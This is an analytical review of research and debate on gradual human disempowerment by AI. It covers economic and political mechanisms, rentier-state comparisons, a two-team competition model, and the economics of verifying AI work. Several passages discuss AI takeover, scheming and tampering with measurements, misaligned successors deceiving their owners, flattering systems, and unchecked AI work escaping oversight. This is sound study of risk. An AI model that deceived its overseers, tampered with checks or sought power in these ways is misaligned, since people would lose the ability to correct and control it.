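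Drago and Laine describe a similar process inside large office-based companies, which they call pyramid replacement. Companies first hire fewer beginners, because this saves money without dismissals. A company that hires nobody and loses a tenth of its staff each year will shrink by more than half in seven years. Later, perhaps during a recession, companies dismiss their remaining junior staff, and better systems then replace middle managers and eventually executives. Drago and Laine call the final stage, a company with no human staff, their most speculative, and they accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical investors could slow the earlier stages. Even a partial version would increase the correction delay, because fewer people would have been trained to take the work back.

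### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and households buy 70 of them. If the economy then grows tenfold while household spending doubles, people are twice as rich but buy only 14 per cent of what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that nearly all the rest could eventually go to AI operations, such as vast computing centres running calculations that no person understands or has any use for.

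Official figures would show a boom, and people might live on investments or government payments without hardship. But if people own the companies that buy the other 86 per cent, they could in principle tell those companies to spend differently. So the scenario also requires that owners have lost control of their companies, as the pump company's board did, or that people no longer own the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

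In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. This could happen through competition for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household earns \$100 a day and spends \$30 of it on food, housing and heating. Its income doubles, but data centres and automated factories bid for the same land and electricity, pushing the cost of these necessities up eightfold. The household now needs \$240 a day for necessities but earns only \$200. Entertainment might be almost free by then, because it takes little land.

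Companies might also stop making things people need. If makers of cooling systems for data centres pay far more for pumps than water companies do, a pump manufacturer could stop making pumps for waterworks, and towns would struggle to repair their water supply. But companies already serve many tiny markets, so this is likely only if people can't pay enough or the manufacturer can't easily make both kinds of pump.

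Neither mechanism needs deceptive AI. Whoever owns the land and power stations becomes richer when their prices rise, so the people in danger are those who own very little. A government could protect them by reserving farmland, rationing electricity or taxing the landowners. For either mechanism to cause absolute disempowerment, then, governments must fail to act or people must become unable to defend their property rights. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered the second possible in earlier work that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

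Kulveit and colleagues say that people need substantial resources to flourish and that permanently losing those resources could plausibly lead to extinction. They quote a 2024 forecast by Critch, who saw an additional 50 per cent chance that people would gradually give up control to AI in a way that led to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. This was his personal estimate, and the paper has no model of its own for calculating a probability.

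### Taxes, citizens and regulation

The danger grows if governments also stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. A government that wanted a productive workforce had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

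Automation could reverse this process. When the pump company replaces a thousand workers, the government loses their income tax and collects more tax on the company's profits. The finance ministry then gains less from a skilled population and more from keeping the company profitable and in the country. If the company asks for weaker rules on automated contracts, ministers have more to lose by refusing. Weaker rules then allow further automation, which shifts more of the tax base from wages to profits.

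Irwin and colleagues use a formula by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to capital, so $1-\alpha$ is the labour share, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to taxes. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, chosen only as an example, the limits are:

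| Labour share of income | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 60% | 46% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% |

In this example, a government that spends 35 per cent of GDP could pay for everything with labour taxes until the labour share fell below about 42 per cent. Below that level, it would need other revenue however high it set labour tax rates. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxes on consumption. They warn that profits are hard to tax because a multinational company can move ownership of its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country. Being able to do this also strengthens the company's position in bargaining over regulation.

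The government could use the new revenue to support people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would replace lost income, but they think it shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. People who once paid for the government would depend on the government, which could threaten to cut their payments. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to act against protesters, but that protection would weaken if machines did their work.

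The loop is weakest where elections work well. Workers who lose their jobs pay less tax but keep their votes, and they have a strong reason to use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing voters, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. If people also come to rely on AI for news and analysis, they might judge the effects of automation largely through automated systems. A news feed that selects whatever holds people's attention may leave out a slow change in who makes decisions, even if everything it shows is true. The tobacco campaign delayed regulation but didn't prevent it. However, researchers could count deaths from lung cancer, and there is no comparable count of lost influence. Later critics argued that the paper underestimates social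 resistance.

### What oil-funded states suggest

No government has yet relied mainly on taxes from AI, so both works use "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources, as a comparison. According to resource curse theory, rulers who can sell oil have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, and those citizens are often worse off than people in countries with more varied economies.

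Autocracies rich in natural resources have a mixed record of providing for their citizens. Drago and Laine cite a study by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, the same autocrats had ruled them since then, and both earned slightly over \$8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's findings on Oman.

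Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that some build welfare states because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in an automated autocracy. The ruler could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might prevent a revolt from ever becoming a serious threat. Their objection is reasonable, but it relies on a prediction about what AI would do for rulers, not on evidence from oil states.

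Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth over \$1.7 trillion, more than \$300,000 per inhabitant, and its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who noted that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and an active press, long before it discovered oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries avoided the damage.

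Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent from oil. But Norway and Congo have similar shares and very different outcomes, so a rise in corporate taxes to 30 per cent of revenue would not be enough to predict a country's future. Congo is also a doubtful example of the resource curse. Drago and Laine stress its \$24 trillion in untapped minerals, but minerals in the ground don't pay a ruler anything, and the World Bank passage they quote points to a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. Causation may also run the other way, since a country that has failed to build other industries will depend more on its mines.

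The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about states in general. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes can neglect them, but strong institutions can prevent this if they exist beforehand. That is somewhat encouraging for established democracies. But even oil states need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and Norway still collects most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Advanced AI might replace people in all these roles. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has tried to do. Rulers who relied on AI would not have that reason.

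A country might also put itself at a disadvantage if it copied Norway and its rivals did not. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that competition between states limits which forms of government survive. If a new technology makes unequal societies more powerful, others may have to become more like them, even if everyone's life gets worse.

### Power that stays with a few people

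Kulveit and colleagues worry that power may pass to AI systems, while Drago and Laine expect a small number of people to keep most of it, at least for a while. Their "intelligence curse" is that companies and governments lose any incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. This would happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. A wealthy owner who wants a colony on Mars could have machines build it without paying anyone a wage.

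They also argue that this would end social mobility. Today, an investor still has to find talented people and persuade them to work for him, and a poor but talented person can use her skills to become rich. If anyone with money can buy any amount of expert work from AI, the investor no longer needs her, and she can't compete with him. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that concludes inequality has only fallen sharply after total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic, so they don't expect governments to share the new wealth voluntarily. In their best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but few can change their position. In their worst case, slow competition for power leads to extinction.

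In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from Beren Millidge that counts against the idea of a permanent ruling class. English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but still lost ground to entrepreneurs, so owning a lot when growth speeds up doesn't guarantee a large share later. But those entrepreneurs were people, and if automated companies take the place of entrepreneurs this time, today's rich might lose their position without anyone else gaining it. The main dispute over the paper became whether obedient AI and wider ownership could prevent either a permanent ruling class or this loss of position to automated companies.

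### When smaller harms end in collapse

Kulveit and colleagues mention Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk as related work, and both accounts involve an economy and a state that weaken each other. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones haven't appeared in large numbers. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a fairly small shock can spread from one system to the next.

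This path needs no AI takeover either, but it depends much more on people deliberately misusing AI, including for biological weapons. A gradual handover can end without a collapse, so the two paths call for partly different precautions. Backup suppliers and sturdier power grids would make a collapse less likely, but they would do little to keep people in charge and could make it easier for an automated economy to keep running without people.

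## 2025 and 2026: would obedient AI and shared ownership prevent it?

Kulveit and his co-authors expected institutions to drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its operator wanted. Several people who follow AI safety rejected that part of the argument. They agreed that most people could lose influence but thought somebody would keep it, because anyone with an obedient and highly capable AI system can ask it where things are heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes their case most fully. It is a set of rough notes, and its author also tried to defend the scenario against his own objections.

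### People could ask where they are heading

Suppose the pump company's directors have an intent-aligned system that forecasts better than any consultant. Before letting it choose investments without their approval, they ask what this will mean for them in ten years. If it answers that they will no longer be able to change anything, they will presumably look for another arrangement. One critic of the paper, in an online exchange with a defender, found it very hard to believe that powerful people would never ask such a question.

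The directors can act on the answer without an agreement with their rivals, because they and the shareholders who elect them want to keep their own power. The critic thought this selfishness would be enough to leave some people in control of most resources. If a few companies still escaped their owners' control, everyone else could use the courts against them. Christiano had defended aligned companies in a similar way in 2021, and the critic extended the argument to governments.

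The number of people who would have to cooperate might also be small. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a few states and AI companies will dominate, with perhaps dozens of people in control of them. These people would deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish a broken promise, and honest AI systems could help them negotiate. It cannot identify a way for Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies to end up powerless. At worst, it suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought for resources, then take charge of what the systems had won.

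He also doubts that people should want to keep all these decisions. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that are better motivated and better informed. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. On this view, whether decisions are good for people matters much more than who makes them. That may be right, but people who rely on an excellent trustee still need enough control to find out if they misjudged the trustee or if the trustee has changed, and to choose another one.

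Another reason for optimism is that a gradual loss of control happens in public over years, so people could study it as it develops and use better AI to respond. A coup or an AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, and somebody powerful will be fighting to complete it. The essay's author therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until it is under way. But people can lose the means of correcting the problem while they watch it develop. The pump company's directors will understand automated purchasing much better in its tenth year than in its first, but by then the company will employ no human buyers.

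His most technical objection concerns AI systems that are slightly misaligned but not hostile, the case where the gradual path seems most distinctive. He argues that companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment for years while the handover continued, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these systems were roughly on people's side, each generation would improve the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Shulman had said much the same about the middle of Christiano's story. The essay leaves two gaps. The systems might do poor research without trying to hide it, or companies might know how to build truthful AI and choose not to sell it.

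Another critic listed three conditions that he thought would keep people in charge:

- People can prevent their AI systems from lying seriously or tampering with measurements, if they want to.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values.
- No country gets into a war so desperate that risking humanity's destruction looks sensible.

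He was least sure of the first condition. He put the chance of scheming by AI systems that can replace people at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance of serious lying and tampering without scheming, despite some effort to prevent it, at perhaps 10 per cent. He accepted that once any condition failed, the feedback loops the paper describes would make it hard to restore. One of the paper's co-authors mostly agreed with him about the conditions but expected the one on property rights to fail first.

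### A small group might keep the power

If these arguments are right, they protect people who own the machines or hold high office, so the critics mostly expect power to become concentrated. If nobody earns wages, income goes to those who own capital. If governments don't need citizens, officials and business leaders can ignore them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes this outcome as plausible and worrying, and notes that ordinary market forces could bring it about without anyone setting out to seize power.

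He guesses that all humans losing power despite having solved the technical problem of alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

Another participant in the debate gave a figure of about 40 per cent for a much broader group of outcomes, including gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. He put a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 per cent after precautions. The 40 per cent figure is compatible with the ten-to-one ratio because it includes concentrated power, which is on the other side of the comparison in the ratio. A reader of commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cited Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger for the view that the problem is real but not really an existential threat by itself.

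Whether a few people or no people are in charge may make little difference to someone who owns no shares and holds no public office, but it greatly changes the remedy. If a few people will stay in control, the urgent task is to limit what they can do with obedient machines, but limiting their power won't help if competition will remove them as well.

### Whose wishes the systems would follow

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit said that the convincing versions of his scenario hold even if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He agreed that the scenario would not hold if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. The essay's author replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would make him worry much less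 about gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit also asked who a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the US government as an institution, people in office might just approve whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would have moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and he expected both officials and citizens to resist. The essay's author asked why people in office would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. Kulveit answered that a leader is often more a servant of an institution than its master. For example, a chief executive who stops pursuing growth may soon be replaced.

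He illustrated this with Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say in the taxes and could spend the money. The king now has practically no such power. A reader objected that the monarchy did not lose it quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who refused. The example shows that a ruler's title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

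People might also have good advisers and ignore them. Steve Byrnes, another participant, called this the conservation of wisdom, meaning that an AI system that follows a person's wishes won't make the person wiser. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls, and Byrnes saw no reason to think he would have treated an AI economist differently. People may also prefer systems that flatter them. The essay's author imagined companies that stop offering truthful AI because its answers embarrass them, and eventually lose access to it themselves. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought employees would have strong reasons to keep a truthful system for their own use.

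### Two teams, and the cost of being sure

The paper's defender answered the first critic with a small model. Two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, compete. Both start with people in charge, then decide whether people should stay in charge for the next week. At the end of the week, only the more powerful team survives. The people in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B give the same instruction, but add that they must remain in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, but its people would no longer be in charge.

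The reasoning fits in one line. Let $S$ be all the plans a team could follow, $S_H$ the plans that keep people in charge, and $P(s)$ the power that plan $s$ produces. Then

$$\max_{s \in S_H} P(s) \le \max_{s \in S} P(s)$$

because B chooses from a shorter list. The two sides are equal if the best plan happens to keep people in charge. If it doesn't, B is weaker, and it loses however small the difference is. Both AI systems obey their instructions, and neither deceives anyone or cooperates with the other. The model therefore needs no takeover, but it does need a contest that only one side can survive.

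The critic questioned that rule and asked how much power B would lose if both teams could survive. He also changed B's instruction so that its people asked for as much power as possible for themselves. Their AI could then run everything as fast as A's, as long as it let people decide how to use the resources in the long run. It would also have to keep them alive, but he put the cost of feeding everyone at only around 1 per cent of world output today. B would lose almost nothing and would win an even contest about half the time.

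Under this answer, the people in B give up every decision except the final one. They will then have to understand what they own well enough to give a sensible instruction, and the system will have to obey after years in which nobody checked it.

If alignment is still unsolved, B pays more. In the critic's example, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and B spends one extra month on safety. It still finishes first if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the chance that B wins with its people in control is

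$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

compared with 1/2 if safety took no time and always worked. The critic regarded this as a loss that people suffer once, because well-aligned systems would then help to align their successors. The defender expected the cost to return again and again. If B had to win three such races in a row, each from a fresh start, its chance would be 1 in 216.

Even a complete solution to alignment might not end the race, because people would also need good evidence that a particular system is aligned. The defender expected this assurance to stay extremely expensive. A careful company would pay for it and wait for the results, while a reckless one would decide that its system seemed fine and release it. If both systems were aligned, the reckless company would gain a competitive advantage, and the careful one would get no benefit from its spending.

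The defender also imagined an honest AI system that offers to build its owner a successor. The successor will beat the competition, but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner who expects to lose without it may accept. If the owner accepts five such offers, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five successors are aligned is about 59 per cent. Nobody deceives the owner before a misaligned successor is built, but that successor could then deceive the owner or take control.

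An agreement between the teams would avoid all of this, but each would have to trust the other's AI. In an example from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one country's system would need to inspect all the data and code behind the other country's system. The other country refuses because it can't be sure what the inspecting system will do with the information, so each system would have to pass an inspection before it could carry one out. A co-author of the paper said that his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, and that he wasn't certain. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make threats they can't withdraw.

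### Duvenaud's estimate

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, defended the pessimistic view in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He had led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. He agreed with the critics that AI advisers that truly serve people's interests are the best reason for hope, but he saw two ways they could fail.

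People can see a disaster coming and still be unable to stop it. His examples were the approach of the First World War and the way companies become more bureaucratic as they age, although everybody knows it happens. An aligned adviser also doesn't change what the market rewards. Clickbait makers already know what they are doing, and they would lose viewers if they switched to long educational videos.

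Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that he worries governments won't let citizens have such advisers. A system fully loyal to its user would help them organise a very effective protest, or a coup. He expects governments to keep obedient systems for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted versions. The critics' argument would then still apply to presidents, but not to most other people.

When Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview how he divided the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave a single figure of 70 to 80 per cent for "doom", meaning that by 2100 the world will have lost almost everything he values. People might not literally be dead, but they might, for example, exist only as poor digital copies that nobody runs, in a civilisation that no longer aims at anything worthwhile.

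The figure covers more than the gradual path. Duvenaud said the most likely future was some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster loss of power, such as a coup. The figure also depends heavily on his values, because he counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. If he thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was good in itself, he would put the probability at only 5 to 10 per cent. The remaining risk would be mainly that one stable ruler might impose the wrong values. He also admitted that he had no decisive story for how people would lose even a small permanent income from the machine economy.

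### An economy that makes only what people buy

That income is central to the critics' case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems don't receive wages, everything they earn goes to their owners. If they do receive wages, anyone can make more of them cheaply, so competition should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on. They would have nothing left to save, and a government could tax anything that did remain. A commenter answered that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs, invest the difference and build lasting advantages.

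Whether income is enough depends on what it can make the economy do. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which people do no work at all, not even management. He uses a model by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Each production process $k$ runs at a rate $z_k$, using up some goods and making others. The net output of good $i$ is

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_k z_k\,(a_{ik} - b_{ik})$$

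Here $e_i$ is the supply from nature, $a_{ik}$ is how much of the good process $k$ makes when it runs at a rate of one, and $b_{ik}$ is how much it uses. No $x_i$ can be negative. Whatever is left over goes to human consumers, and $p_i$ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. Goods that only machines use have a price of zero. Production meets McAllester's optimality condition if no small, feasible change would increase the value of what people buy at current prices:

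$$\sum_i p_i\,dx_i \le 0$$

By Kantorovich's result, production meets the condition exactly when the goods that only machines use can be given "shadow prices" at which every process in operation breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. Separate companies pursuing profit can therefore arrive at the same arrangement as a planner who wants to serve consumers.

Suppose a tonne of iron makes either one pump or four pans, and all the iron goes into one or the other. People pay \$100 for a pump and \$25 for a pan, so at a shadow price of \$100 a tonne, both manufacturers break even. If people then want more pans and the price of a pan rises to \$30, the pan maker earns \$20 on every tonne, and moving iron from pumps to pans would produce more value. The customers have redirected production through their purchases, even though none of them has a job.

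The condition also rules out the worst form of Alexander's closed loop, in which two companies trade steel and mining robots and never sell anything to people. The companies would use up iron that could have been made into pumps or pans, so at the shadow price at least one of them would make a loss.

However, people need money to have this influence. McAllester compares purchases to votes and points out that rich people get more votes. A family with no income has no effect on prices, so production could be optimal in his sense while the family starves. He sets fairness aside in the mathematics, but notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone received the same basic income. The model doesn't cover who would pay for this income or why they would keep paying.

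It also assumes that only people are final customers. If companies that own themselves could buy computing power for their own purposes, their spending would affect prices too, and the economy might serve them very efficiently. Purchases are also a proxy for what people want, and Christiano had described how companies might raise sales by manipulating customers. Kulveit argued in his comments that culture largely determines what consumers want, so machines that produce most of the culture could change the demand that is supposed to guide them.

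The condition describes a single moment. McAllester notes that a real economy would keep changing, that somebody would have to keep measuring prices, and that the process might develop alignment flaws along the way. The condition can also miss a new product that people would love, because a good that nobody sells yet has a price of zero.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

During the transition, most people will still earn their spending money by working. Part of what they save also pays for the machines that replace them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without those savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which investors can own and multiply like a machine. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

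$$B = \sigma^K Y^K + \sigma^\Lambda Y^\Lambda - T \ge 0$$

$Y^K$ is the income from physical capital and $Y^\Lambda$ is the income from artificial labour. The two $\sigma$ terms are the shares of these incomes that are saved. $T$ is the minimum investment needed to maintain the existing machines and AI and to automate further tasks at the required pace.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 50 and the owners of machines and AI receive the other 50. If the owners save 40 per cent, they save 20 units. Further automation costs 23, so the other 3 must come from workers' savings. Some years later, output is 98, but workers receive only 30 and owners receive 68. The owners now save 27.2 units, so they can pay for further automation without workers' savings, even if its cost has risen to 25.

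Output fell in this example, and Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can increase the savings that fund it even while making the economy less productive. This can happen when AI takes over tasks that people still do better. The lost output reduces savings, but the shift of income from workers to owners can increase them by more. For breakaway to last, each further step in automation has to generate enough new savings to cover its extra cost.

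Before breakaway, rapid automation can undermine itself, because falling wages reduce the savings that pay for the next round. After breakaway, this limit no longer applies. In the model, investors can also start relying less on workers' money while it is still useful to them, because they expect wages to shrink.

Breakaway doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Whether more artificial labour lowers total wages depends on how easily it can replace people, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If capital receives a third of income, total wages fall when the elasticity is above 3 and rise when it is below 3. Close to full automation, total wages can fall towards zero while average pay in the few remaining jobs stays the same or rises.

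The model also doesn't specify who owns the machines. The owners could be a handful of billionaires or a pension fund that belongs to everyone. The model includes no deception and no cooperation between AI systems, but it also has no voters or governments. Its main worked case assumes that automation can't go backwards. The result is therefore about money and doesn't show that people would be unable to reverse the handover.

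Wages could give a misleading signal during this period, because pay can rise before it collapses in Korinek and Suh's simulations. In their model, automation pushes wages down by leaving more workers competing for the remaining tasks, while investment pushes wages up by making those tasks more valuable. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages eventually collapse. If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages may keep rising.

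So two countries could have the same rising wages today and be heading for very different outcomes. People would also feel the least need for a share in the machines while their pay was still rising, even though that is when they would have the most bargaining power, because companies and governments would still need them.

### Income, decisions and rules

Suppose a national fund owns the pump company, and every citizen has an equal share in the fund. The citizens receive the profits, so they have money to spend, and McAllester's condition gives them some influence over what the economy makes. But shared ownership doesn't determine who makes the company's decisions. The software still chooses the prices and the suppliers, and the fund's managers probably use other software to judge how well the company is doing.

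In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming that people will control AI systems because they own them. He expects owners to let their systems act alone because this works better, and those who insist on supervising to lose to those who don't. This doesn't require the systems to be misaligned, disobey anyone or plot together. His argument relies on the same competitive pressure as the two-team model, so it is weaker for a fund with no serious rivals, which can supervise its companies closely and accept lower profits.

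Now suppose the citizens learn that one of the company's foundries is poisoning a river. They have the power to order the fund to change supplier or to elect a government that bans the practice, and an honest AI adviser would make both easier. But if the company sells abroad, rivals that still use cheap foundries will take some of its customers, and the citizens' dividends will fall. A citizen who lives by the river may think the change is worth the loss, but the others may not, and they have a financial reason to vote against her.

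Shares and dividends also exist only because of rules, so the protection they offer depends on who can change those rules. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. But a later government could repeal the law, and the courts would still have to protect the investments. A commenter compared the owners to pensioners, who may go hungry if they lose their pensions, whereas workers who lose their savings can keep earning.

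Rules also limit who can make the best investments. The same commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If such companies sell shares to the public only after they have grown enormously, early investors will already have made most of the gains. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they are more likely to enrich a small group of insiders than to transfer wealth to machines.

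Duvenaud expects politics to become harsher if most people live on state payments. People who create their own wealth don't usually make their neighbours poorer, but if the total paid out is fixed, he told Wiblin, one group can gain only at another's expense, and campaigning becomes the main way to get ahead. He thinks governments would restrict the right to protest if perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of the population were free to do it all day. He acknowledged that the total need not be fixed, since people could campaign together for larger payments from a growing economy.

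Equal shares in a permanent fund would reduce this conflict, because no official would have to decide which group deserves more. But the government would still have power over the fund. Citizens who still work can strike if the government tries to take it from them. Once the economy runs without their labour or savings, they have to rely on their votes, the courts and the willingness of soldiers and police to obey the law.

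## 2026: when checking costs more than doing

Owners, voters and courts can correct a company only if somebody has found out what it is doing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which checking work costs far more than doing it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) They argue that as AI makes work cheap, verification becomes the scarce resource. They derived their results from equations they chose, and didn't use data to estimate how large any of the effects are.

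### Two costs and four zones

The cost of having AI do task $i$ is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

$\mathcal{H}_i$ is how complex the task is, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is the private knowledge that firms hold, such as records of past decisions. Twice the computing power halves the cost. The cost of having a person check the result is

$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

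Here $w$ is the checker's pay, $t_{fb}$ is how long it takes to learn from the outcome whether the work was good, and $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience. An experienced buyer may see at once that a foundry's bid is unrealistically low, while a novice has to wait until the castings crack.

By this formula, a decision whose results take ten years to appear costs 120 times as much to check as one whose results appear in a month. No company pays an inspector to wait that long, but Catalini and his co-authors count the whole period because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake. Experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. If a buyer with twice the experience earns three times the pay, her checks cost 50% more.

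In the model, AI takes over a task when $c_A$ is below the human wage $w$, and people can afford to check it when $c_H$ is below a budget $B$. The share of all tasks that meet the first condition is $m_A$, and the share that meet the second is $m_H$. The "measurability gap" is the difference:

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

The verifiable share, $s_v$, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Together the conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with invented figures for the pump company:

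| Zone | Is AI cheaper than people? | Can the company afford to check? | Example | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices to deliveries | 40 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Choosing a foundry for ten years | 30 |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing an old pump at a waterworks | 10 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling a quarrel between the founder's heirs | 20 |

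AI is cheaper for 70 tasks and people can afford to check 50, so the gap is 20 per cent. But AI does 30 tasks that nobody checks. The gap is smaller because the 50 include ten repair jobs, which people can check but no machine does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from $m_A - s_v$, the share of all tasks that AI does and nobody checks, which is 30 per cent here.

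More computing power moves tasks into the two automated zones, and a loss of human experience moves tasks into the zones where checking costs too much. The prediction that doing tasks will outpace checking them depends heavily on how the equations are set up, because they include computing power in the cost of doing a task but not in the cost of checking it.

### Why a firm would skip the check

Suppose AI does a task for \$10 and a full check that finds every error in time costs \$50, so checked work costs \$60. Without the check, errors cause an expected loss of \$60, of which the firm bears \$15 and its customers and neighbours bear the rest.

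| | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | \$60 | \$60 |
| Unchecked, firm bears \$15 of the loss | \$25 | \$70 |
| Unchecked, firm bears the whole loss | \$70 | \$70 |

The firm saves \$35 by skipping the check, and other people lose \$45. If the law makes the firm liable for the whole loss, unchecked work costs it \$70, so the firm pays for the check and society saves \$10.

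Partial liability may change nothing. A firm that bears half of the \$60 loss still skips the check, because unchecked work costs it \$40 in total and checked work costs \$60. It starts checking only when its share of the loss exceeds \$50, or 83 per cent. A cheaper check would also change the firm's choice. If the check cost \$12, even the firm that bears only \$15 of the loss would buy it, because checked work would cost \$22 in total and unchecked work \$25.

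*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. The reviewer was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5 per cent. In almost every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to that threshold. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The experiment covered one model and provides no direct evidence about people, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people also engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

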